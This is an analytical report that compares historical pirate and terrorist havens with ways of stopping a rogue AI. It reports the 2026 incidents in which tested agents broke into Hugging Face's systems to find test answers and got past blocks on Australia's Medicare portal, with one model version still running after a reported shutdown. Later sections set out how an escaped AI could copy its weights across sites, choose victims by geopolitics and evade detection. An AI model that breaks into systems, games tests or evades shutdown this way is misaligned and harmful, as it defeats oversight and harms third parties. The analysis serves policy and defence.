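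Portugal's navy kept Algerian ships out of the Atlantic by guarding the Strait of Gibraltar until 1793, when a British consul arranged a truce between Portugal and Algiers. Algerian corsairs then sailed through the strait and captured 11 American ships within about two months. Many Americans believed Britain had intended this, though Britain said it was helping an ally. In 1795 the United States agreed to pay Algiers $642,500 and to send naval supplies every year. With gifts and extras, the settlement cost nearly $1 million, more than Congress had first budgeted to build six frigates against the corsairs.

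### Two American wars, a bombardment and a conquest

Tripoli's ruler wanted payments like those Algiers received, and declared war on the United States in May 1801 when he did not get them. President Jefferson sent warships, and Sweden fought alongside the Americans until 1802. In 1803 an American frigate ran aground off Tripoli, and the roughly 300 men aboard were captured. The war ended in 1805 after a small force of mercenaries and American marines marched across the desert and captured the town of Derna. Tripoli gave up its claim to tribute, but the United States paid $60,000 for the prisoners and continued to pay Algiers.

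Algiers resumed attacks on American ships in 1812, while the United States was at war with Britain. An American squadron arrived in June 1815 and captured two Algerian warships, and within two weeks Algiers had signed a treaty that ended American tribute payments. These victories protected only American ships, and the corsairs went on capturing Italians.

On 27 August 1816 a British and Dutch fleet bombarded Algiers for about nine hours and destroyed most of its ships. The attackers lost about 140 men. The ruler freed more than 1,000 captives and promised to stop enslaving Christians, but he rebuilt his defences, and some corsairs were soon at sea again. In 1818 the European powers discussed a joint naval force but did not create one, partly because Britain did not want Russian warships in the Mediterranean. The next year a British and French squadron went to Algiers to demand an end to the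 raids, and the ruler refused.

France finally closed the haven at Algiers in 1830, mainly for reasons other than piracy. It had quarrelled with Algiers over an old debt for grain, and its unpopular king wanted a victory. After a three-year blockade failed, some 35,000 French soldiers landed in June and took the city in three weeks, over British objections. The conquest of the interior lasted decades and killed hundreds of thousands of Algerians.

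Corsair raiding had already declined before any of these campaigns. A French priest counted about 25,000 Christian captives in Algiers in the 1630s, and by 1816 there were fewer than 3,000. The treaties with the strongest navies probably explain part of that decline. But French ships bombarded Algiers in the 1680s, so Europeans could reach the city almost 150 years before anyone ended the raids for good.

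### Who sheltered Somali pirates?

No government has controlled all of Somalia since 1991. Pirates there began by extorting "fines" from foreign fishing boats, then turned to hijacking merchant ships for ransom. Any country's navy may arrest pirates on the high seas, but not in another state's territorial waters. The researchers Denys Reva and Timothy Walker describe in Daily Maverick how pirates used Somalia's waters as a refuge.

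*The Pirates of Somalia* (Percy and Shortland, 2009) found that pirates did better where Somalia was less chaotic. There were no reliable statistics on fighting, so the study used reports from weather stations. An aid-funded agency was paying local people to send in rainfall readings from the country's old stations. When a station stopped reporting, its staff had usually fled or could not leave home, so the number of silent stations gave a rough measure of fighting. The share of old stations that the agency had managed to put under contract gave an equally rough measure of how easily people could do business.

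Percy and Shortland compared these measures with monthly attacks from January 2000 to June 2009. Attacks fell when more stations were silent and rose when more were under contract, though the contract effect was small and they could not detect it in the Gulf of Aden alone. In their best-known example, piracy stopped for several months in 2006 while an Islamist movement fought for the pirates' anchorages. But that movement was also punishing pirates, so the pause may reflect policing as much as disorder.

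Shortland's later work makes the finding more convincing by explaining it. *In Somalia, Political Stability Benefits Pirates* (The Global Observatory, 2013) notes that pirates sometimes had to hold a ship and feed its crew for as long as three years, in plain sight of the coast. A shipowner would not pay if a rival gang might seize the ship again on its way out, so pirates paid local leaders for safety. *The Business of Pirate Protection* (Shortland and Varese, 2012) distinguishes the pirates from their protectors, who were clan elders with militias.

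Local leaders in Somalia sheltered pirates where they had little else to tax. Hijackers took merchant ships to remote coasts where people lived by herding, not to the southern ports, where armed groups could tax trade. The same Islamists who opposed piracy near the southern trade routes tolerated it further north. The port of Bosasso began helping foreign navies once it could export cattle again. Money mattered more than the strength of the state. Somaliland, a breakaway region in the north-west, had few pirates despite its weak institutions. *Order beyond the state* (Hastings and Phillips, 2018) attributes this largely to a shared belief that Somaliland is orderly.

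A rogue AI that relied on fuel deliveries and technicians would need local order at least as much as the pirates did, so a place in total collapse would make a poor haven. Governments looking for likely havens should pay more attention to calm areas whose leaders earn little from legitimate trade.

### What piracy cost the victims

*The welfare cost of lawlessness* (Besley, Fetzer and Mueller, 2015) uses contracts for hiring bulk carriers to compare voyage prices on routes that pass Somalia with those on other routes, before and after attacks jumped in the spring of 2008. Shipping on the exposed routes became 8–12% more expensive. The increase was smaller in the monsoon season, when small boats struggle to attack, which suggests that piracy caused it. The paper estimates that the pirates earned about $120 million at a cost to everyone else of more than $630 million, over five times as much.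 An early draft had put shipping costs at $0.9–3.3 billion, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

A tax of well under 1% on passing ships would have raised as much as the pirates did. The victims could have paid Somali leaders more than those leaders gained from piracy and still saved money. But Besley, Fetzer and Mueller (2012) point out that the cost of piracy fell on all trade between Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and that collecting from so many payers is hard. A 2013 World Bank report, summarised in Global Policy's *The Pirates of Somalia*, recommended paying local leaders to refuse anchorage and monitoring whether they did. Unlike Barbary tribute, this money would have rewarded the absence of raids, and anyone with a satellite picture could have checked for hijacked ships. Monitoring a district paid to keep out hidden computers would be much harder.

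### Navies, guards and courts

In June 2008 the United Nations Security Council allowed states working with Somalia's government to pursue pirates into its waters. Another resolution in December extended the permission to operations on land. The government controlled little territory, but its consent spared foreign navies a dispute over sovereignty. EU helicopters used the permission in May 2012 to destroy pirate boats on a beach.

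The EU, NATO and an American-led coalition each ran a naval mission against Somali pirates. China, Russia, India and Iran sent their own warships, and naval officers met in Bahrain to coordinate patrols. Jefferson had failed to arrange similar cooperation against the Barbary pirates. Countries cooperated this time because Somali pirates attacked ships from every major trading country, and none of those countries could expect to gain from the others' losses.

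The navies had more trouble finding courts to try pirates than finding the pirates. According to Percy and Shortland, the navies encountered 611 pirates between August 2008 and October 2009. They released 358 at once and handed 242 over for prosecution, and the other 11 died. Kenya and the Seychelles agreed to hold trials, and JURIST's *International Maritime Bureau reports piracy at lowest levels since 2006* (2014) mentions other trials in France, the United States and Abu Dhabi.

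Shipowners meanwhile strung barbed wire along their decks and built citadels, strongrooms where the crew could lock themselves in. From about 2011, many also hired armed guards, as more flag states allowed it. Somali pirates apparently never hijacked a ship with armed guards in those years.

The International Maritime Bureau (IMB), part of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), counts the attacks that shipping companies and captains report. The table draws on its annual figures, including those in *International Maritime Bureau 2011 Global Piracy Report* and ICC's *Somali pirate clampdown caused drop in global piracy, IMB report reveals* (2014).

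| Year | Attacks by Somali pirates | Ships hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | More than 200 | 47 |
| 2010 | 219 | 49 |
| 2011 | 237 | 28 |
| 2012 | 75 | 14 |
| 2013 | 15 | 2 |
| 2014 | 11 | 0 |
| 2015 | 0 | 0 |

### Why did the attacks stop?

Naval patrols cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks stayed above 200 a year for three years after the patrols began. Percy and Shortland found that when a warship interrupted an attack, another attack became less likely the next day but more likely soon afterwards. Patrols in the Gulf of Aden also seemed to push pirates into the open ocean. Their updated paper, *The Business of Piracy in Somalia* (2010), predicted that piracy would be difficult, if not impossible, to control, but it had almost vanished within five years.

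Their own data suggest one reason. Attacks rose about four months after a successful hijacking, roughly the time needed to collect a ransom and buy new boats and weapons. In 2011 attacks increased but hijackings fell by 43%, so the gangs had less to invest. Attacks collapsed the following year. Guards and better-protected ships may have started this decline by making attacks fail.

But the navies became more aggressive at about the same time and began attacking the larger vessels that pirates used as floating bases. ICC's *Piracy falls in 2012* (2013) reports that the IMB credited navies, guards and precautions by crews together. No country tried one measure without the others, so nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed. Local leaders may also have become less willing to shelter gangs that brought in less money.

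None of these measures put anyone in charge of the coast. Winn and Lewis, in *European Union Anti-Piracy Initiatives in the Horn of Africa*, concluded that the measures had not dismantled the pirate networks and were a costly stopgap. Stable Seas' *Somali Waters* (2019) still described those waters as largely ungoverned, although there had been hardly any attacks for years. According to an essay for the SSRC, an American research council, foreign navies spent roughly $2 billion a year, while Somaliland's coast guard had an annual budget of $200,000. The naval figure is disputable, since governments pay for their warships wherever they sail.

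### The return of the pirates

NATO ended its mission in 2016, and piracy briefly returned in 2017. In February 2022, Somalia asked the Security Council not to renew its permission for foreign navies to enter Somali waters, citing four years without a recorded attack (Permanent Representative of Somalia to the United Nations, *Letter dated 26 February 2022*, 2022). The permission lapsed that March, so foreign navies again needed Somalia's own consent.

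In December 2023 Somali pirates hijacked the cargo ship *Ruen*, their first success against a large merchant ship since 2017. Houthi forces in Yemen had begun attacking ships in the Red Sea, which drew warships away. Indian commandos freed the *Ruen* three months later. MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026) reports IMB counts of eight incidents in 2024 and five in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, Somali pirates attacked 15 ships and hijacked eight, the only hijackings worldwide, according to The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Piracy in 2026 Fell to 1992 Levels Despite Somalia-Yemen Surge* (2026). These numbers are still a small fraction of the peak.

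The 2026 cases show that pirates depend heavily on getting a ship to the coast. In September six pirates boarded the *Glamor* in the Gulf of Aden, but the crew had shut down the engines and locked themselves in the citadel. EUNAVFOR's *Resolution of a Piracy Incident in the Gulf of Aden* (2026) reports that the pirates left after a Japanese aircraft flew over and EU warships approached. On 28 November pirates seized a cargo ship off Yemen, where the crew took the same precaution. ABC Color's *Los hombres armados que secuestraron un buque de carga frente al Yemen* (2026) reports that the pirates abandoned that ship too.

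Pirates who reached Somalia could hold ships for months. EUNAVFOR's *Update on the Piracy Incidents off the Northern Coast of Somalia* lists five ships taken there between April and August. Police from Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia, stormed two of them in late September. They freed one crew unharmed and arrested up to 21 suspects, but five crew members died on the tanker *Honour 25*, which pirates had held for five months. Pirates abandoned two other ships after more than four months and still held the fifth in mid-October.

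### Comparing the two campaigns

| | Barbary states | Somalia |
|---|---|---|
| Protectors | Governments | Clan elders and militias |
| Why others tolerated it | Corsairs mostly hurt weaker competitors | Cost spread over many countries and companies |
| What stopped the raids | Conquest | Navies, guards and safer ships, for as long as they remained |
| Time taken | Almost 150 years after the French bombardments | Seven years from the first UN resolution to a year without attacks |
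| Main cost | Tribute, several wars and a colonial conquest | Perhaps $2 billion a year for navies, plus guards and dearer shipping |

How governments responded to a rogue AI would depend partly on whom it harmed. If it attacked banks and hospitals everywhere, governments would have the same reason to cooperate as they had against pirates off Somalia. If it stole mainly from one bloc, a rival bloc might tolerate it or even buy a treaty with it, as Britain did with Algiers. An AI that understood this could choose its victims accordingly, although the rival bloc would have to consider that the AI might attack it later.

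Suppressing the AI's activities without removing its haven would probably require governments to persist longer than the navies did. Governments could protect likely targets and freeze the AI's earnings until its attacks no longer paid for its chips, much as failed hijackings seem to have deprived the pirate gangs of money. But while pirates who earn nothing have to find other work, and their boats and weapons wear out, a rogue AI could survive as stored weights and start again when governments cut their spending on defence.

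## What does it cost to deny a safe haven by force?

The navies that fought Somali pirates mostly left the pirates' hosts alone. In Afghanistan, the United States and its allies overthrew the government that sheltered al-Qaeda, the jihadist network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, then fought for twenty years but failed to keep that government from returning to power.

### Sanctions before the war

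Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, lived in Sudan until 1996, when its government made him leave under pressure from the United States, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. He moved to Afghanistan, where the Taliban, an Islamist movement, captured Kabul a few months later. In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed 224 people. The United States fired cruise missiles at Afghan training camps where it hoped to find bin Laden, but missed him.

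In October 1999 the UN Security Council demanded, in resolution 1267, that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden for trial. They refused, so other countries had to ground Taliban aircraft and freeze their money. Resolution 1333 of December 2000 added an arms embargo and a demand to close the training camps. The sanctions had little effect. The Taliban had few foreign ties to lose, because only three governments recognised them as Afghanistan's rulers. Al-Qaeda was also paying them about $20 million a year, according to 9/11 Commission staff.

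Less than nine months after the second resolution, al-Qaeda's hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, still would not hand over bin Laden. The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, and a week later a Taliban minister offered to discuss sending him to a third country if the bombing stopped. President George W. Bush refused. The Taliban lost Kabul in November and Kandahar, their last stronghold, in December. Bin Laden escaped to Pakistan, where American commandos killed him in 2011.

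### Twenty years of war

Afghan militias overthrew the Taliban in two months, with support from American air power and a few hundred CIA officers and special forces. Nearly all the cost came afterwards, as foreign troops tried to build an Afghan state that could resist the Taliban, whose leaders had found a safe haven in Pakistan. The main cost estimates come from *What We Need to Learn* (2021), by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, and from Costs of War, a research project at Brown University.

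| | Inspector general | Costs of War |
|---|---|---|
| American spending | $837 billion on fighting and $145 billion on reconstruction | $2.3 trillion |
| American troops killed | 2,443 | Similar |
| Allied troops killed | 1,144 | Similar |
| Afghan troops and police killed | At least 66,000 | About 69,000 |
| Afghan civilians killed | More than 48,000 | About 46,000 |
| All direct deaths in Afghanistan | No total | About 176,000, including Taliban fighters |

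Costs of War gives a higher total because it includes operations in Pakistan, interest on war borrowing, veterans' care and the growth in the regular military budget that it attributes to the war. How much of that growth to attribute to the war is a matter of judgement. By its figures, the United States spent about $317 million a day, so the war cost as much every hour and a half as al-Qaeda had paid the Taliban in a year. In December 2025 the inspector general estimated that waste, fraud and abuse had consumed $26–29 billion of the reconstruction money.

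These figures are a better guide to what it might cost to stop anyone from rebuilding a data centre after an attack. They are of little use for estimating the cost of the attack itself, because bombing a building doesn't require governing the country it is in.

### Afghanistan since the withdrawal

In February 2020 the Taliban promised the United States that they would not let al-Qaeda use Afghan soil to threaten it or its allies. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving. On 31 July 2022 an American drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor, on the balcony of a house in central Kabul. The United States could still kill an al-Qaeda leader with no troops in the country, but al-Zawahiri had felt safe enough to live in the capital.

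The Taliban's spokesman said in August 2026 that al-Qaeda "does not exist at all" in Afghanistan, according to Ariana News' *Mujahid rejects UN sanctions monitoring team's report on foreign militant groups*. No UN member state supports this claim, according to the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026). The same monitoring team's *Sixteenth report* (2025), which covers the Taliban, describes senior al-Qaeda commanders living in Kabul under a government that hosts them but controls them tightly and limits what they do abroad. One country told the monitors that al-Qaeda has at most 100 members in Afghanistan and that the Taliban make them stay at home, according to the news site Afghan Paper's summary of the team's December 2026 report.

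Al-Qaeda's South Asian branch seems to have more freedom. Its leaders are believed to be in Kabul with Afghan identity papers, and UN monitors attribute an attack in Delhi to the branch, according to Zee News' *United Nations report links November 2025 Red Fort blast to AQIS*. The Taliban have also let about 250 members of a Uyghur militant group join their police (Rahmati, 2026, *UN Report Finds Al-Qaeda and Other Militant Groups Afghanistan*).

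The Taliban have done much less to restrain the Pakistani Taliban (TTP), a separate group that is trying to overthrow Pakistan's government. The TTP has 6,000–7,000 fighters in Afghanistan, according to Afghan Paper, and by some estimates it attacked Pakistan more than 600 times in 2025. Pakistan reportedly responded with air strikes that October, and closed border crossings were costing the Afghan economy about $1 million a day. The Taliban tried to rein in the TTP by moving about 2,000 fighters and relatives away from the border, according to BolNews' *UN Report*, but the attacks increased.

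The Taliban share a long history with the TTP, which partly explains their leniency. They also have more reason to fear the United States than to fear Pakistan. A host might similarly stop a rogue AI from attacking a superpower while letting it rob a neighbour.

### How much was the sanctuary worth?

The 9/11 Commission concluded that al-Qaeda could not have carried out an attack as complex as September 11 without a sanctuary. Its leaders needed time and space to plan, and somewhere to train recruits and pick the best. American intelligence agencies estimated that 10,000–20,000 fighters had passed through camps that bin Laden supported. The commission recommended that the U.S. government identify every actual or potential terrorist sanctuary and have a strategy for each.

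Paul Pillar, a former deputy head of the CIA's counterterrorist centre, disagreed in a *Washington Post* article in 2009, when President Barack Obama was deciding whether to send more troops to Afghanistan. Pillar accepted that al-Qaeda would use a haven, but he questioned how much more dangerous it would make the group, since the most important preparations for the 2001 attacks had happened in German apartments, Spanish hotel rooms and American flight schools. He added that terrorists could increasingly organise over the internet.

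Pillar is right about where the work was done, but he understates what the camps contributed. Several of the men who became pilots travelled from Hamburg to Afghanistan in late 1999. They intended to fight in Chechnya, but al-Qaeda's leaders in Afghanistan recruited them for the plot. Al-Qaeda might have found other pilots without a haven, though probably not as quickly. Pillar was also asking a different question from the commission, which was explaining one attack. He wanted to know whether the reduction in risk justified tens of thousands of troops.

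*Al-Qa'ida's (Mis)Adventures in the Horn of Africa* (2007), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, examines al-Qaeda's attempt to work in a country without a government. It draws on captured letters and reports from operatives who went to Somalia in the early 1990s to train local fighters. Somali clan leaders took their money but kept their own priorities. Moving people and supplies was slow and expensive, and nobody protected the operatives from bandits. The report argues that Kenya suited al-Qaeda better because it had working roads, banks and telephones and a government too weak to police them well. Foreign forces were also less free to intervene in Kenya than in Somalia, which had no government to object.

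This agrees with the evidence on Somali pirates, who also did better where there was some order. It complicates plans to deny havens by force, because war can leave a country too disordered to be a good haven, while successfully rebuilding it might make it a better one.

A rogue AI would depend on its haven differently from a fighter, who no longer needed a camp once he had trained there. Destroying a site would stop every copy of the AI running there at once, but the AI's weights are even easier to move than a trained fighter.

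### When may a state use force on another's soil?

The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Security Council affirmed this right the day after the September 11 attacks in 2001. It never expressly authorised the invasion of Afghanistan, but few governments objected. The Taliban had sheltered al-Qaeda openly for years. Force is harder to justify when the host has not sided with the attackers.

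Under the unwilling or unable doctrine, the victim of an attack may use force against the attackers in another country if that country's government will not or cannot stop them. The United States relied on it in September 2014 to justify to the UN its bombing of Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent. The law professor Ashley Deeks traced the idea back to the law of neutrality, under which a country at war could act against enemy forces in a neutral country that failed to expel them. A practice becomes customary international law only if states follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it. In a 2012 article, Deeks found many cases in which states had acted on something like the doctrine, but none in which a state clearly said it did so because the law required it.

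Deeks proposed conditions to make the doctrine harder to abuse. The victim should prefer cooperation, ask the host to deal with the threat and give it a reasonable time to act. It should also assess the host's abilities fairly and consider its past behavior. The victim could skip the request if the host was colluding with the attackers or might warn them.

Deeks and Elena Chachko counted about ten states that had explicitly accepted the doctrine by 2016, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Russia, Turkey and Israel. Syria, Cuba, Ecuador and Venezuela had objected. Most states had taken no clear position, but the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, opposes any reinterpretation of the Charter's rule on self-defence. Mexico and Brazil have also criticised attempts to widen the rule. In 2004 the International Court of Justice described self-defence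 as a response to an armed attack by one state on another, which seems to exclude attacks by private groups that no state directs.

The doctrine would be hard to apply to a rogue AI. Stealing money is not an armed attack, so an AI that funded itself by fraud would give its victims no right to use force, however much it stole. An AI that killed people by disabling hospitals would come closer to making one. If the host did not know the AI was there, it would be neither unwilling nor unable to act until somebody told it. But telling the host could alert the AI, which might need only hours to send its weights elsewhere. Deeks's exception for hosts that might warn the attackers would probably cover this, though a government could then use it to justify bombing almost any data centre without notice.

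### Is a data centre easier to hit than a fugitive?

American intelligence took almost ten years to find bin Laden, who lived in a walled house without a telephone or an internet connection. A data centre is harder to hide because it gives off detectable heat, needs visible power lines or fuel deliveries, and stays in one place.

Data centres are vulnerable to drone attack. On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged one in Bahrain by landing nearby. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-fighting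 systems caused further damage. Banks and payment services lost access to their systems (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

After Iranian strikes hit its data centers, Amazon first expected repairs to take "at least a day", according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Further attacks took its whole Bahrain operation offline in April. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that Amazon said in September it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Attack drones of the kind Iran makes cost perhaps $20,000–50,000 each, while the chips for a 10 MW site cost about $250 million.

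Such a site is hard to defend. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that an attacker can disable a large cluster by hitting its cooling, transformers or generators. Reinforced walls, jamming and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centres.

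The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme are the best evidence on striking buried sites. In June 2025, after Israel began bombing Iran, American aircraft dropped 14 of the largest bunker-busting bombs on two enrichment plants, Fordow and Natanz. Twelve hit Fordow, which lies under a mountain. The crews aimed at its ventilation shafts, and a buried data centre would also need shafts to get rid of its heat. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back by one to two years. But the UN's nuclear inspectors could no longer account for some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Iran could have moved in a few vehicles. The United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites again in 2026.

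A model file is far easier to replace than enriched uranium, which took Iran years and thousands of centrifuges to produce. A strike on an AI site could therefore gain time only by destroying chips.

An attacker would also have to know what a data centre was running. On the day of the 1998 strikes on Afghanistan, American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, partly because a soil sample seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. Outside experts disputed the evidence, and American officials later became less certain of it. The strike cut off a major source of Sudan's medicines. A data centre running a rogue AI looks much like one processing a bank's records, and its heat shows how much power it uses but not what for.

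### Threatening sabotage in advance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that governments use this vulnerability as a deterrent. They argue that a state close to building an AI far more capable than people would threaten its rivals whether or not it kept control of the AI. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects this should hold back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

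Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments agree in advance on how severe each kind of response is. The mildest is spying on a rival's developers. Next come secret sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. After that come physical attacks on those buildings and, as a last resort, threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think governments will rarely need physical attacks. They recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. Burying a project would make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could attack it before it was finished.

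Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, argued in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. Everybody can recognise a nuclear launch, but a government may not know when a rival's AI project has become dangerous, or whether its sabotage has worked. An uncertain government might attack too early or wait too long.

The proposal is aimed mainly at governments building powerful AI, but it could also discourage a government from sheltering a rogue AI, because the host would risk its own data centres and power stations. Threats of this kind failed with the Taliban, though. Before 2001, American officials told them they would be held responsible for further attacks by al-Qaeda. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence needs rational governments and does not work well on extremists or rogue regimes, so they want to keep such groups from getting large numbers of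 chips.

Deterring the AI itself would be harder. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an escaped system that copies itself to scattered data centres and steals money as North Korea does. They warn that once one powerful AI is loose, people may never regain control. Saboteurs would have to find every copy, and threatening to destroy one site would do little to deter a system that had copies elsewhere.

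### What strikes cannot reach

Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf had moved their work elsewhere, many by using backups, before Amazon declared their data lost. A rogue AI with a copy of its weights in another country could do the same, losing the chips at the bombed site but keeping its abilities.

Suppose the AI runs at n sites, and attackers have an independent probability d of finding and destroying each of them. The chance that they destroy all of them is

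d^n

If bombing had a 90% chance of destroying each of ten sites, it would destroy all ten only about 35% of the time. On average, it would still remove 90% of the AI's computing power, which could greatly reduce the damage the AI does. How long that lasts depends on whether the AI can get new chips. If it could double its remaining computing power every four months, it would recover fully in about 13 months. If nobody sold it any chips, it would stay at a tenth of its former computing power. Bombing therefore works best together with controls on chips. Some of the sites would probably be in friendly countries, where police with a warrant could shut them down.

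### If the host has nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran all lacked nuclear weapons when other states bombed their nuclear sites. North Korea has never been attacked this way, although the United States considered it in 1994, 12 years before the country's first nuclear test. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads. A 2022 North Korean law permits a nuclear strike if the leadership judges that an attack on the country's important strategic assets is imminent, and the leadership could decide that a data centre is such an asset.

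Nuclear weapons do not make a country immune to small attacks. American forces killed bin Laden in nuclear-armed Pakistan without its permission. In May 2025 India struck what it described as terrorist camps in Pakistan, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Kashmir. The two countries fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. But neither operation threatened the Pakistani government's survival. If a host country's rulers regarded an AI as their protection against stronger enemies, they might see an attack on it as the start of an attempt to overthrow them.

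If a government thought a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe equally bad, a strike with a 2% chance of starting the war would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of the catastrophe by more than two percentage points. Destroying one of ten copies might not reduce it that much. Secret sabotage would be less likely to start a war, since the host might not know who was responsible or could pretend not to know. Other countries could also refuse to sell chips to the host, but the site would keep running on the ones it already had.

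## Could states act together against a rogue AI today?

Governments that agreed a rogue AI was dangerous would first try to find the computers it was running on and have someone switch them off, with bombing a data centre as a last resort. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, give some idea of how quickly companies and governments would notice a rogue AI, tell one another and act.

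### How long the 2026 incidents took to discover

Two of the incidents are well documented. In July, agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. In the other incident, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got around blocks on the Medicare statistics portal, which publishes figures on Australia's national health insurance, and read files that were not public. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident and from the Australian government's emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day.

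| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| Victim noticed | Within days | Not until OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI noticed | 19–20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Victim closed the way in | By 16 July | 15 September |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | Late September |

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about its agents' behaviour inside the company's network. Staff on duty traced this to a hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal server, so they took it offline, but testing resumed two days later. The agents reached the public internet the next day.

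Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords, and its records contained the address of an OpenAI server, so each company had held part of the evidence for days.

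Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its systems, but only OpenAI could turn them off. OpenAI reported that it had shut down every copy of the experimental models involved by 23 July, but six days later it found another version still running.

The Medicare case took much longer. OpenAI discovered the intrusion while reviewing old agent runs and waited about four weeks before emailing a public mailbox. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked this mailbox once a day. They took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the agent got in, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's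 *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

Australia could close its own portal and investigate whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, but it had no right to switch off a computer in the United States. It didn't need to, because the agent had finished its work and its owner was cooperating.

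Neither case tested a haven, because a known company ran the agents on machines it controlled, in a country friendly to the victims. OpenAI also kept records it could search. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 chips to look for more. A rogue AI would have no company to search its records or notify its victims. The Australian agency had rated the Medicare breach "low impact", so officials might move faster in an emergency, but an AI can send a copy of its weights abroad in less than a day.

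### What one government did in an evening

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had launched days earlier. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no easy way to sort its customers by nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone that night. Citizens of allied countries also lost access, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports. The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

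One government therefore ended a service in every country within hours, without asking any other government's permission. It could do this because Anthropic had to obey American law and had never published the models' weights. A similar order could disable a rogue AI anywhere in the world if the AI depended on remote access to a closed American model, but it would not affect an AI with its own copy of the weights.

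American customers also lost the models for nearly three weeks, although the order did not apply to them. Governments that saw their hospitals and companies lose an American service overnight have a reason to develop their own models or use open-weight ones. A future order from Washington would achieve less as more of them do so.

### What a joint response would need

To stop a rogue AI, governments would have to detect it, locate its machines, work out who or what was responsible, shut the machines down and keep the AI from returning. They can already do some of this.

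Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked 14 specialists what people outside the AI companies could detect. They rated an AI copying itself between servers as hard to spot from public information, but easy if regulators could see private records. Their most promising sign was internet traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that relies on a rented model has to contact one of these companies at every step. An AI running its own weights on its own chips would produce no such traffic, so this method would miss the AI most likely to need a haven. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body independent of AI developers, and acknowledge that nobody has tested their methods on a real loss of control.

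The best guide to the remaining steps is *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting advanced AI. It suggests, for example, tracing a rogue AI through its internet address. The authorities could find and switch off the data centres fairly easily if the AI had spread to only a few, but tracking it down might be "effectively impossible" if it were running on home computers.

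Victims need to know who was responsible for an attack because their legal rights against a host country depend on what the host knew and did. Hugging Face needed a week and OpenAI's help to learn whose agents had attacked it. An attack by a rogue AI might look like the work of the host's intelligence service, and the victim could not rely on the host's denial. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, adds that AIs are unusually hard to identify because they have no bodies and can copy, split and merge at will. Police might shut down one copy without knowing whether it had carried out the attack.

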